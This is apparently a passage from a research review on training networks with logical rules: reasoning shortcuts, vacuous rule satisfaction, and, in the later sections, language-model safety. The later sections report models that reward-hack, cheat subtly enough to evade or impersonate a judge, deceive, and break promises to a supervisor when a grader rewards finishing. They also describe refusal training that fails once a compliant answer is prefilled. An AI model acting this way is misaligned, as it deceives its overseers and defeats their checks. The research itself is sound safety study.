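| Sudoku | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Kand-Logic (visual patterns) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ROAD-R, adapted | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
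| Warcraft routes | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

With a correct formula, semantic loss did not reduce rule-following in any of the 18 tasks. On the sushi rankings, the bare network went from almost always breaking the rule to usually following it, but its F1 score rose by only 0.02. On Sudoku and Kand-Logic, most answers still broke the rule.

The layer had the higher F1 score in seven tasks and semantic loss did in four. In the rest, their scores were equal to two decimal places. The layer's guarantee about outputs therefore did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. The paper gives no results with the layer removed, so its comparison can't show how much of the rule the layer's network had learned.

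Three open language models, with 8 to 117 billion parameters, also wrote the formulas from descriptions in English. When the descriptions were detailed, the largest model produced a usable formula for every task, and 16 of the 18 were equivalent to the experts' versions. The mistakes in other formulas show what each method does with a wrong rule.

For a second pattern task, the smallest model wrote a formula that permitted only 2% of the valid answers. With this formula in the semantic loss, the share of predictions that obeyed the true rule fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The formula excluded most of the labels in the training data, so the penalty and the ordinary loss pushed the weights in opposite directions. When the layer enforced the same formula, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70, because the network could no longer give most of the right answers. Every answer the formula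 permitted was valid, so all the predictions still obeyed the true rule, and a check for violations alone would not have revealed the mistake.

Formulas that were too permissive did much less harm. On CIFAR-10, a simpler set of photographs, two models given less detailed descriptions wrote formulas that permitted about 19 times as many combinations as they should have. With the layer, these formulas gave the same F1 as machine-written formulas that were exactly right, probably because the network learned from the labels to avoid the extra combinations.

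A formula can also permit wrong answers and forbid right ones. The smallest model wrote such a formula when given a less detailed description of the road rules. The layer enforced it perfectly, so every prediction broke the true rules.

Some differences in these results do not come from the rule itself. Semantic loss has the same value for equivalent formulas, but rule-following on Sudoku still ranged from 0.23 to 0.42 across them, presumably because of random variation between runs. The layer's results varied more, with an F1 score on Sudoku of 0.79 for the experts' formula and from 0.30 to 0.84 for equivalent ones. The layer's network supplies numbers for the compiled circuit, so how a formula is written may also affect training, though the researchers do not establish this.

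### Why the penalties worked so unevenly

Penalties made a network follow implications almost perfectly in one experiment and had no significant effect on violations in another. No experiment varied the possible causes of this difference one at a time, so the explanations here are inferred from the test setups.

The rules differed in how much they added to the labels. In the LoCo-LM experiment, training withheld many conclusions, and the rules supplied them. Calanzone and colleagues point out that when a premise is known to be true, a rule that includes this knowledge permits only one combination of answers, so the loss works much like a label for both the premise and the conclusion. This would explain why the advantage disappeared when ordinary fine-tuning had 75% of the facts. In the sentiment experiment, every training sentence already had a label, and only 11% of the sentences contained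 the "but" pattern. On the other 89%, the rule left the network's answer unchanged, so distillation added no information.

The number of rules matters because a prediction fails if it breaks any of them. Suppose a detector satisfied each of the 243 road rules 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would satisfy all of them in only $0.99^{243} \approx 9\%$ of its predictions and break 2.4 rules on average, which is close to what Giunchiglia and colleagues observed. Real violations are not independent, but the calculation shows how a network can satisfy each rule almost always and still fail the removal test on almost every prediction.

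Łukasiewicz logic can also miss violations, as in the earlier example of three lamps. One road rule requires each box to contain at least one of ten kinds of road user or traffic light. Ten scores of 0.1 add up to 1, so the penalty is zero even though every score is far below a cut-off of 0.5. This cannot fully explain why Łukasiewicz logic did not significantly reduce violations, because Gödel logic would penalise the same prediction heavily and did not significantly reduce them either.

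The weight of the penalty also varied. LoCo-LM training used only the rule's loss, so no other loss term opposed it. On ROAD-R, the most accurate detectors always had a penalty weight of 1 or 10, never 100, which suggests that a heavy penalty interfered with recognition. But Giunchiglia and colleagues mention no weight that cut violations significantly, so increasing the weight would probably not have been enough. The 2026 comparison used a weight of 1 for every task, and a weight chosen for Sudoku might have produced more than 23% valid answers.

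Finally, a test that resembles the training data is easier to pass. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that their method beat ConCoRD because the training and test facts were so similar that what a model learns about an albatross is likely to help with a cockerel. By a rough measure of similarity, only 2% of those training facts had a close match in EntailmentBank, and there the same kind of training produced a model that mostly answered yes. But similarity was not enough on ROAD-R, where the detectors broke the rules on video from the same collection they had trained on.

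## Satisfying a rule without learning what it means

A count of violations shows whether a network's outputs fit a formula, but not whether the variable named "red light" responds to red lights. Training usually supplies the formula and the final answers but no examples of what each name refers to, so a network can reach zero violations, pass the removal test and still fail the concept test.

### Reading every bit backwards

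The smallest example is the two-bit task described earlier, in which the training labels indicate only whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 misreads every bit but still gives the right answer every time, because inverting both bits doesn't change whether they differ.

Marconato and colleagues define such a reasoning shortcut with two functions. Let $g$ be the true values in a picture (here a pair of bits), $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rule gives for those values, and $\alpha(g)$ the values that the network reports. Then $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if

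$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(g) \neq g \text{ for some possible } g.$$

The number of shortcuts is the number of $\alpha$ that give the right answers, minus one for the correct mapping. A network that processes both bits together could map each of the four true pairs to any of four pairs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible functions. For each true pair, two of the possible outputs lead to the right answer, so $2^4 = 16$ functions fit the training data and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network has to process each bit separately, it can only output the bits correctly, invert them, or output a constant value. A constant value gives the wrong answer when the bits differ, so inversion is the only shortcut.

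Some tasks have no shortcuts. When a network learns digits from their sums, as the logic tensor networks did, two fours must add up to 8. A network that reads each picture separately can satisfy this rule only by reading a four as 4, and the same is true of every other digit. The task has no shortcuts as long as the training data include enough different pairs.

### Pedestrians and red lights

BDD-OIA labels dashcam images with what the car may do. In a simplified version, the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever either is present makes every decision correctly. Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light mean "stop", and the network can output any of these three for each of them without changing the decision. That gives $3^3 = 27$ functions with perfect decisions, 26 of them shortcuts, even if the training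 data contain every combination.

Marconato and colleagues report that semantic loss, logic tensor networks and probabilistic layers all share these shortcuts, so switching between these methods does not remove them, at least when the network always predicts the same values for the same true values.

A shortcut does no harm if people only use the network to make the same decisions under the same rule, but it becomes dangerous when they reuse the network with another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Since the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road, and a check of the rule against the network's variables would find no violation. Formal verification has the same weakness. A proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" variable is true does not guarantee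 that it stops for pedestrians if the variable does not detect them.

Shortcuts also occur in reinforcement learning. In one game, an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. The order doesn't matter, so an agent that confuses the pickaxe with the gem earns just as much reward, but the confusion can cause problems when a new task asks for only one of them.

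### Checking whether the rules fix each meaning

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes how to look for shortcuts before training. The method treats the meaning of each network output as an unknown and searches for every assignment of meanings that satisfies all the rules. If the intended assignment is the only solution, the rules determine what each output means.

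Suppose four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. Even if each output must stand for a different digit, eight assignments satisfy both rules.

Checking only swaps between two meanings would be quicker, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules say that each output is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two meanings breaks a rule, but the outputs could also mean 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 without breaking any. The method therefore uses a logic solver to search all assignments of meanings to outputs. Deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the search can be very hard in the worst case, but it took about half a second at most on eight benchmarks.

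| Benchmark | Network outputs | Shortcuts found | Shortcuts if all meanings must differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (the two-bit task) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | At least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |
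| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | At least 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

All eight benchmarks have shortcuts, but researchers chose them to study this problem, so the table does not show how common shortcuts are elsewhere. The search stopped at 10,000. For the visual logic and driving tasks, the rules came from only two to eight artificial examples, so a full training set might rule out many of the shortcuts.

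The method also needs explicit rules, and it considers only readings in which each output has one fixed meaning. An older tool, countrss, estimates the number of shortcuts instead of listing them, by encoding the problem as a logical formula and running an approximate model counter on it. It too assumes that the network processes each object separately.

### How often networks learn the wrong meanings

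A network may not learn the shortcuts that a task allows, so researchers also have to compare the concepts it learns with the true ones. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) did this for several methods in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, with ten training runs per method.

MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Networks trained with semantic loss got 99.6% of the sums right but only 42.9% of the digits. The table above lists just two shortcuts for this task, and both misread 2, 3 and 4. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. It gets 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 right, but would give 5 for 3 + 4. On test data unlike the training data, the networks got 0.5% of the sums right.

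On MNIST-EvenOdd, a similar task with all ten digits, a network trained with semantic loss got 97.4% of the sums right but only 0.3% of the digits. On the driving task, DeepProbLog, the language for combining networks with probabilistic logic, had an F1 score of 0.64 for the actions and 0.10 for concepts such as pedestrians and traffic lights. In all three tasks, the answers alone would have been very misleading about what the network had learned.

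### Labels, extra rules and extra tasks

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the example with four outputs and eight possible assignments, two labels are enough. Once the first output is labeled 0, the last must mean 3, and labeling either of the middle two determines both.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* tests a repair procedure that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output to exclude it, and repeats. The four MNIST tasks needed only one or two fixed meanings, but Kandinsky needed eight and BDD-OIA needed 21. Those were all the outputs in each task, so the rules saved no labels. The procedure reportedly failed on SDD-OIA, which is puzzling because fixing all 21 meanings should leave nothing ambiguous.

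These figures concern the rules, and a real network can still misread a concept whose meaning is fixed in theory. Marconato and colleagues collect results in which concept labels prevented all shortcuts on the arithmetic and visual logic tasks but not on BDD-OIA. The three other remedies that researchers had tried on BDD-OIA also failed to prevent all shortcuts. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest.

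One way to reduce labelling is to give the network a few labelled examples of each concept and have it classify new pictures by similarity to them. In theory this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, if pictures of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network. Large pretrained models could also supply labels cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which such models misidentified basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better.

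Adding a rule requires no labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding to the driving task the rule that red and green traffic lights are never on together. If the data include pedestrians in front of green lights, a network that classifies those pedestrians as red lights breaks the new rule. But a network that classifies every red light as a pedestrian still satisfies both rules, so the extra rule removes only some of the shortcuts.

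More varied tasks can help in the same way. Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and get both sums right. If it must also predict whether the first digit in each sum is larger than the second, this reading fails, because 3 is larger than 2 but 1 is not larger than 4. But reading the digits as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still gives the right answers on both tasks.

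Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product instead, and write that only the correct reading then gives the right answers. This is not quite true of their example, since swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together would exclude every wrong reading. Adding two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would also do this, because they fix the meaning of 5 and then of the other digits. When more varied examples are available, using them can take less work than adding a new task.

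Some remedies need no extra labels or rules. For example, engineers can require the network to reconstruct the picture from the concepts it reports. This stops the network from merging two digits into one concept, because that concept would not specify which digit to draw. But it does not prevent inversion, since a network can draw a 0 whenever it reports a 1.

### Keeping several meanings open

When the data do not determine a meaning, a network can at least be uncertain about it. But as explained earlier, a single network with independent outputs cannot represent this kind of uncertainty.

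BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty about both concepts but not about green lights, which all the networks recognise. An ensemble of five to ten networks is usually enough, but training it takes several times as much computation as training one network.

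Neurosymbolic diffusion models need only one network. They begin with every concept hidden and fill in the values over several steps, using those already filled in. In the two-bit task, the model could choose 0 or 1 for the first bit with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second. Each step treats the remaining concepts as independent, so existing methods for computing with rules still work, but the finished values can depend on one another. Training rewards the model for restoring hidden concepts, giving the right answer and spreading its probability over different readings. At inference, the model samples several complete readings, applies the rule to each and returns the most common answer.

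The table shows van Krieken and colleagues' results on MNIST-Half. "Unfamiliar" refers to test data unlike the training data. Calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence in its digit readings and how often those readings are right, so lower is better.

| Method | Sums right | Digits right | Sums right, unfamiliar | Digits right, unfamiliar | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
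| Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% | 38.9% | 70.6% |
| DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 39.0% | 69.4% |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 99.2% | 43.3% | 6.3% | 39.5% | 36.8% |
| Diffusion model | 99.1% | 71.2% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 4.6% |

BEARS made the networks less overconfident but hardly improved their readings. The diffusion model improved both confidence and readings, presumably because it did not commit to one wrong reading. It still got most of the unfamiliar sums wrong, and on MNIST-EvenOdd it got almost none of them right and read only 20.3% of the digits correctly. In the driving task, its F1 score for concepts was still very low at 0.19, about the same as for BEARS and better than DeepProbLog's 0.10.

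The diffusion model also has drawbacks. Its results depended heavily on how the researchers weighted the parts of the loss. The method suits only rules that compile into a compact circuit or answers that split into separate parts. Within those limits, it can handle large problems. On maps with 900 squares, it found the shortest path 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method.

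Knowing which concepts are uncertain also reduces the labelling needed, because people can label those concepts first. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing what to label this way works better than relying on the confidence of an ordinary neurosymbolic network, which tends to assign high confidence to wrong interpretations.

### Rules that never apply

A rule of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy it by never reporting A, without learning anything about B. This is called vacuous satisfaction. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes it as a particular problem when rules provide most of the training signal.

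Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, measured this problem with handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes in the training data and instead supplied the rule that a picture shows a 6 if it shows a 9 when turned upside down. The table gives accuracy on all digits, followed by three measures for sixes alone.

| Training | Accuracy | Rule satisfied | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 |
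|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 89.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 98.9% | 49.7% | 97.7% |

With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on nearly every six but never recognised one. The gradient helps explain this. Suppose the network gives an upside-down 6 a probability $a$ = 0.7 of being a 9, and gives the upright picture a probability $b$ = 0.01 of being a 6, because it has never seen that label. The semantic loss is $-\ln(1 - a(1-b))$. After the softmax, it pushes the score for "9" down $(1-a)/b$ times as strongly as it pushes the score for "6" up, which is 30 times here. Lowering the probability of the "if" part is the wrong correction in this case, although it was usually the right one for the ravens discussed earlier.

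This network shows how rule training can change a disposition in the wrong direction. It did very well on the removal test, where the bare network followed the rule on 97.0% of sixes, compared with 27.4% for the network trained without the rule. In a transfer test on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, it satisfied the rule on 98.8% of sixes. But it had learned to avoid reading upside-down sixes as nines without learning to recognise sixes, and its accuracy on USPS was 48.7%, compared with 75.4% without the rule.

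Li and colleagues changed the loss so that training also adjusts how much each side of the rule counts. If $S(\text{not } A)$ and $S(B)$ measure how far each side is from being true, the penalty is

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \; \tau\, S(\text{not } A) + (1-\tau)\, S(B).$$

The weight $\tau$ changes gradually along with the network and can differ from picture to picture. A second part of the method automatically balances the rule against the ordinary loss. The network then recognised 97.7% of the sixes. On USPS, its accuracy was 80.2%, close to the 82.1% of a network trained with every label.

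The formula itself doesn't favour B, since the minimum puts all the weight on whichever side is closer to being true. The labelled nines probably helped, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a network that learns not to read it as one risks misreading real nines. The method may therefore work less well where no labels discourage the network from satisfying the rule by making its condition false.

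The language model trained on implications then gave wrong answers to almost all negated statements, a change that its training rule likewise did not penalize. For "if" rules, researchers can use the separate measurements in the table as a simple check. Besides counting violations, they can take inputs where A and B are both true and count how often the network reports B.

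## How deep trained behavior goes in language models

Honesty matters much more in a language model than valid routes or completed Sudokus do, but a program can't check it in the same way. None of the experiments covered so far used a logical loss to train honesty or similar conduct. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of training, mainly reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples, so applying it to logical losses is always an inference.

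### What a formula can name

A formula can only constrain variables that a program can compute. A program can easily find banned words by searching the text. The detoxification experiment described in *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2024) used a list of 403. A parser can check a format. For consistency between answers, the variable is the probability that the model says "yes" to a statement.

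A rule for honesty might be "if the model asserts a statement, it takes the statement to be true". A program can often identify what a text asserts, but it is harder to check what the model takes to be true. The probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a statement is true shows only how it will answer, and a dishonest model's answers differ from what it takes to be true.

The closest a formula can come to requiring truthfulness is requiring consistency, and a model can be consistent while giving false answers. Suppose a model answers every question with the opposite of the truth. It satisfies the negation rule because it gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. It also satisfies "if it is a bird, it is an animal" for an albatross, because it denies both. It would break that rule for a dog, which it would call a bird but not an animal. A few labeled facts would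 also reveal the problem, as they do for the reasoning shortcut that inverts every bit. But labels are available only where people already know the answer, and a model could be truthful on those questions and untruthful on all others.

To put deception or intent into a formula, engineers would need a learned classifier that estimates its probability from the text or the model's internal activity. The formula would then inherit the classifier's mistakes.

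Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, trained models this way to avoid toxic language. They argue that pseudo-semantic loss cannot handle complex or implicit constraints, so they only require that a toxicity classifier accept the output. After each token, a smaller network estimates the probability that the finished text will pass, which is the quantity $h$ from exact constrained decoding. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities by this estimate approximates the exact filter. An earlier method, NADO, applies this filter while the model generates text. Meng and colleagues instead use it in training. They penalize the model for differing from its own filtered output, update the filter as the model changes, and repeat for five rounds.

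The table shows their results for Llama-7B, a 2023 model, on two sets of prompts. Lower is better.

| Method | Average toxicity score | Toxic outputs on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.315 | 23.0% |
| Filter during generation | 0.289 | 14.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 12.3% |
| Training towards the filter | 0.261 | 10.9% |

The trained model did better without a filter than the original did with one. With another model, Falcon-7B, and a mixture of toxic and ordinary training text, the two methods tied at 7.3%, though the trained model kept more of its general knowledge. Fine-tuning Llama-7B on toxic comments with the penalty made it better at recognizing toxic text even as it wrote less of it, with its own toxicity score falling to 0.288. Without the penalty, the score rose to 0.344.

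Meng and colleagues treated the rule as a hard requirement, yet about one ToxiGen output in nine still broke it. The same classifiers defined and measured toxicity, so these figures can't reveal the classifiers' mistakes. The researchers warn that a poor classifier may rely on superficial cues, which the model may then learn. Deception would probably be harder to classify than toxicity, because a reader can usually recognize an insult from the text alone, but recognizing a lie requires knowing the facts and what information the model had.

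### Training against an imperfect detector

A detector's mistakes change the semantic loss. Suppose a model answers one kind of question honestly 60% of the time and deceptively 40%, and a detector flags 90% of the deceptive answers and none of the honest ones. The detector then flags 36% of all answers and misses deceptive answers that make up another 4%. Based on these flags, the rule holds with probability 0.64, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.446.

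If training made the model match the exact filter's distribution, the flagged answers would disappear and the probability of every other answer would be multiplied by 1/0.64. Honest answers would rise from 60% to 93.75%, and undetected deception would rise from 4% to 6.25%. Deception as a whole would fall by more than four-fifths, but a test that used the same detector would miss all the deception that remained and find no violations.

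The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same result. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average over one round of selection is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $z$ measures the trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favors each variant, and the bars mark averages. Here $w$ is 1 for answers that pass the detector and 0 for the rest, and $z$ is 1 for undetected deception. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.64 × 0.04 = 0.0144, and dividing by 0.64 gives 0.0225, the rise from 4% to 6.25%.

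*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not change. By the same reasoning, a penalty for deception would teach a model little unless the training inputs sometimes led it to deceive.

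Deception becomes more likely if an undetected lie also scores better on the task. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of such a lie against an honest answer. In the example, those odds start at 1 to 15 and reach 16 to 15 after four rounds, while the detector still reports nothing.

Reinforcement learning has produced failures of this kind. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, describe earlier work in which models trained against a language-model judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, or to impersonate it. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later. GRAFT, their alternative to penalizing flagged outputs, confines what the model learns from those outputs to a separate set of weights, which engineers delete after training. In experiments with small models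 and simple monitors, this also removed cheating that the monitors could not detect.

One monitor they mention is a keyword detector, which is in effect a short logical formula. So a formula might be useful for deciding which weights an update may change, as well as for computing a penalty. In either use, if a program can check a rule exactly, as it can with the rules of Sudoku, there are no undetected violations for training to favor. The danger comes from learned classifiers and from formulas that omit part of what people want. A classifier in the loss may also miss some of what the model can produce if it is weaker than the model, which is the same problem that underlies the theorem on filtering.

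### Behavior that depends on the first few words

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this training can be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that it mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. A trained model is very likely to start with an apology or a refusal, but if someone supplies the first words of a compliant answer instead, the model often continues it.

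A logical penalty could have the same weakness, and the traffic-light formula shows why. Let $a$ be the probability that the model does not start with a refusal, and $b$ the probability that it then breaks the rule. If refusals never break the rule, the semantic loss is $-\ln(1 - ab)$, the same expression as for two lamps that must not both be on.

Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.8 before training. The loss is 1.27, and its gradient with respect to $b$ is 3.2. Training then lowers $a$ to 0.01 but leaves $b$ at 0.8. The loss falls to 0.008 and the gradient with respect to $b$ falls to 0.01, so the penalty now barely changes what the model does after a compliant start. An ordinary removal test would show violations in 0.8% of answers, but the rate would be 80% if a user typed the first few words of a compliant answer.

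This calculation describes a possible outcome, and training might lower $b$ as well. But it suggests that a removal test on a language model should include answers whose opening is already written. Engineers could also train on such answers, which would keep the gradient on $b$ large.

The safety training in these examples left most of the original behavior in place. Van den Broeck describes a stranger case, in which training removed correct behavior. It follows from the 2022 experiment in which BERT relied on the number of rules in a logic puzzle. The researchers had confirmed this reliance by rebalancing the puzzles so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, and accuracy dropped. Van den Broeck warns that there may be countless other statistical hints and that nobody can remove them all from the data, because they are part of the reasoning problem itself.

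In a preview of further work, Van den Broeck reports that a model that starts with weights that solve the puzzles correctly unlearns the procedure during ordinary training. The slides contain no figures or explanation for this, and Van den Broeck writes in them that "we don't understand what is going on".

If the result holds more widely, it also matters for logical losses, because a penalty that is close to zero for both the right procedure and a statistical shortcut does not favor the right one. That would be a problem even if engineers built a rule directly into a network's weights and then trained the network on something else.

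### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments show that training can change behavior far beyond what its examples cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Later studies found similar effects from training on other narrow kinds of misbehavior. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) summarize this work in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, writing that the resulting models may give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. One proposed explanation is that narrow training selects a harmful persona, which shapes the model's behavior in many other areas.

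Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether good behavior spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They also trained a comparison model on ordinary data with the same amount of computation. The first model scored higher than the comparison model on 44 of 53 independent evaluations and significantly lower on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

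In a stricter version, all of the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a set of impossible programming tasks, for instance, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

The control most relevant to logical rules was another model, which the researchers trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. So the improvement depended on what the reward measured, not on the conversations alone. For the model rewarded for good traits, the reward measured how well each answer met written criteria for that situation.

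Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

It is still unclear whether the effects of a logical penalty would spread like this, and the earlier experiments give mixed evidence. Training GPT-2 against a word list reduced toxicity that involved none of the listed words, but training Llama-2 on implications alone left it answering almost every negated statement wrongly. My best reading of the control above is that a formula teaches a general trait only if following it usually requires that trait, and a ban on certain words requires little beyond avoiding them.

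The effects could also be harmful. Suppose a formula requires every factual claim in an answer to have a citation. A program can easily check that a citation is present, but a model with no real source can satisfy the rule by inventing one. Training would then reward fabrication, and the results on insecure code are a reason to worry that the model would become dishonest in other ways. Requiring each citation to match an entry in a database would remove that particular incentive.

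### Learning what the checker wants

A model may behave well in training because it has learned to predict what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a model that does what users want.

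The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with those of OpenAI's leadership. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and training manuals. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The documents described only what each side prefers, so that the models could not imitate examples of AI behavior. The researchers chose fine-tuning over simpler prompt instructions because a capable model might recognize such instructions as a test.

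Each copy was then given a programming task that it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
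|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second task, about falsifying reports, and in harmless questions of programming style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly did what the grader supposedly wanted as training went on, whether that conflicted with users, the company's leadership or EU law. The increase was smaller and less certain on some tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties instead, the results changed little during training.

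Training models to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one style question, the average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The effect may not be universal. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Researchers are now trying to work out when it should appear. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that reward-seeking reasoning needs more diversity to take over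 if it is rarer at the start.

That suggests these training runs differ from a logical penalty. Predicting the grader is useful because it works across thousands of tasks with different scoring. A single fixed formula scores every input the same way, so a network gains little from predicting its checker beyond what it gains from following the rule. A training program with thousands of rules that change from task to task would be more like the o3 run. Both claims are guesses from a toy model, since Højmark and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, not logical losses.

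Their results also show that the removal test is incomplete, because taking the checker away doesn't change what the model has learned about when checkers are present. A language model might follow a rule in settings that resemble training and break it when nothing suggests that anyone is checking. This hardly matters for a small vision network, but a removal test for a capable language model would need a second part. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of the model on documents that make opposite claims about whether a system checks the rule, then count each copy's violations.

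### Whether rule-following would last

In a persistence test, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did the same to a version from before reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | Change, before reinforcement learning | Change, after training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
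| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models became worse at health advice, as intended. The earlier version also became much worse on questions unrelated to health, another case of emergent misalignment, while the model trained on good traits mostly did not. That model also declined less when prompted to act as a bad medical adviser. Its average score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, while the score of a comparison model with the same amount of training fell from 0.395 to 0.144.

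Jagadeesh and colleagues point out an important limitation of the fine-tuning result. The earlier version had received no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any kind of reinforcement learning might have made the model equally resistant.

None of the experiments with semantic loss or fuzzy logic described in earlier sections included a persistence test, so their results don't show how long the effect of a logical penalty lasts, even where the network alone followed the rule almost perfectly.

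The ordinary language-model loss gives a rough idea of when a trained rule will survive fine-tuning. On average, it pushes a token's score up or down in proportion to the difference between how often the token appears in the training text and the probability the model gives it. Suppose a penalty has lowered the probability of a banned word to 0.001 in some context, and engineers then fine-tune the model on text where the word appears there 2% of the time. The difference is 0.019, so training will push the probability back up towards 0.02. If the word never appears in the new text, the push is 0.001 downward, and the rule should survive in that context.

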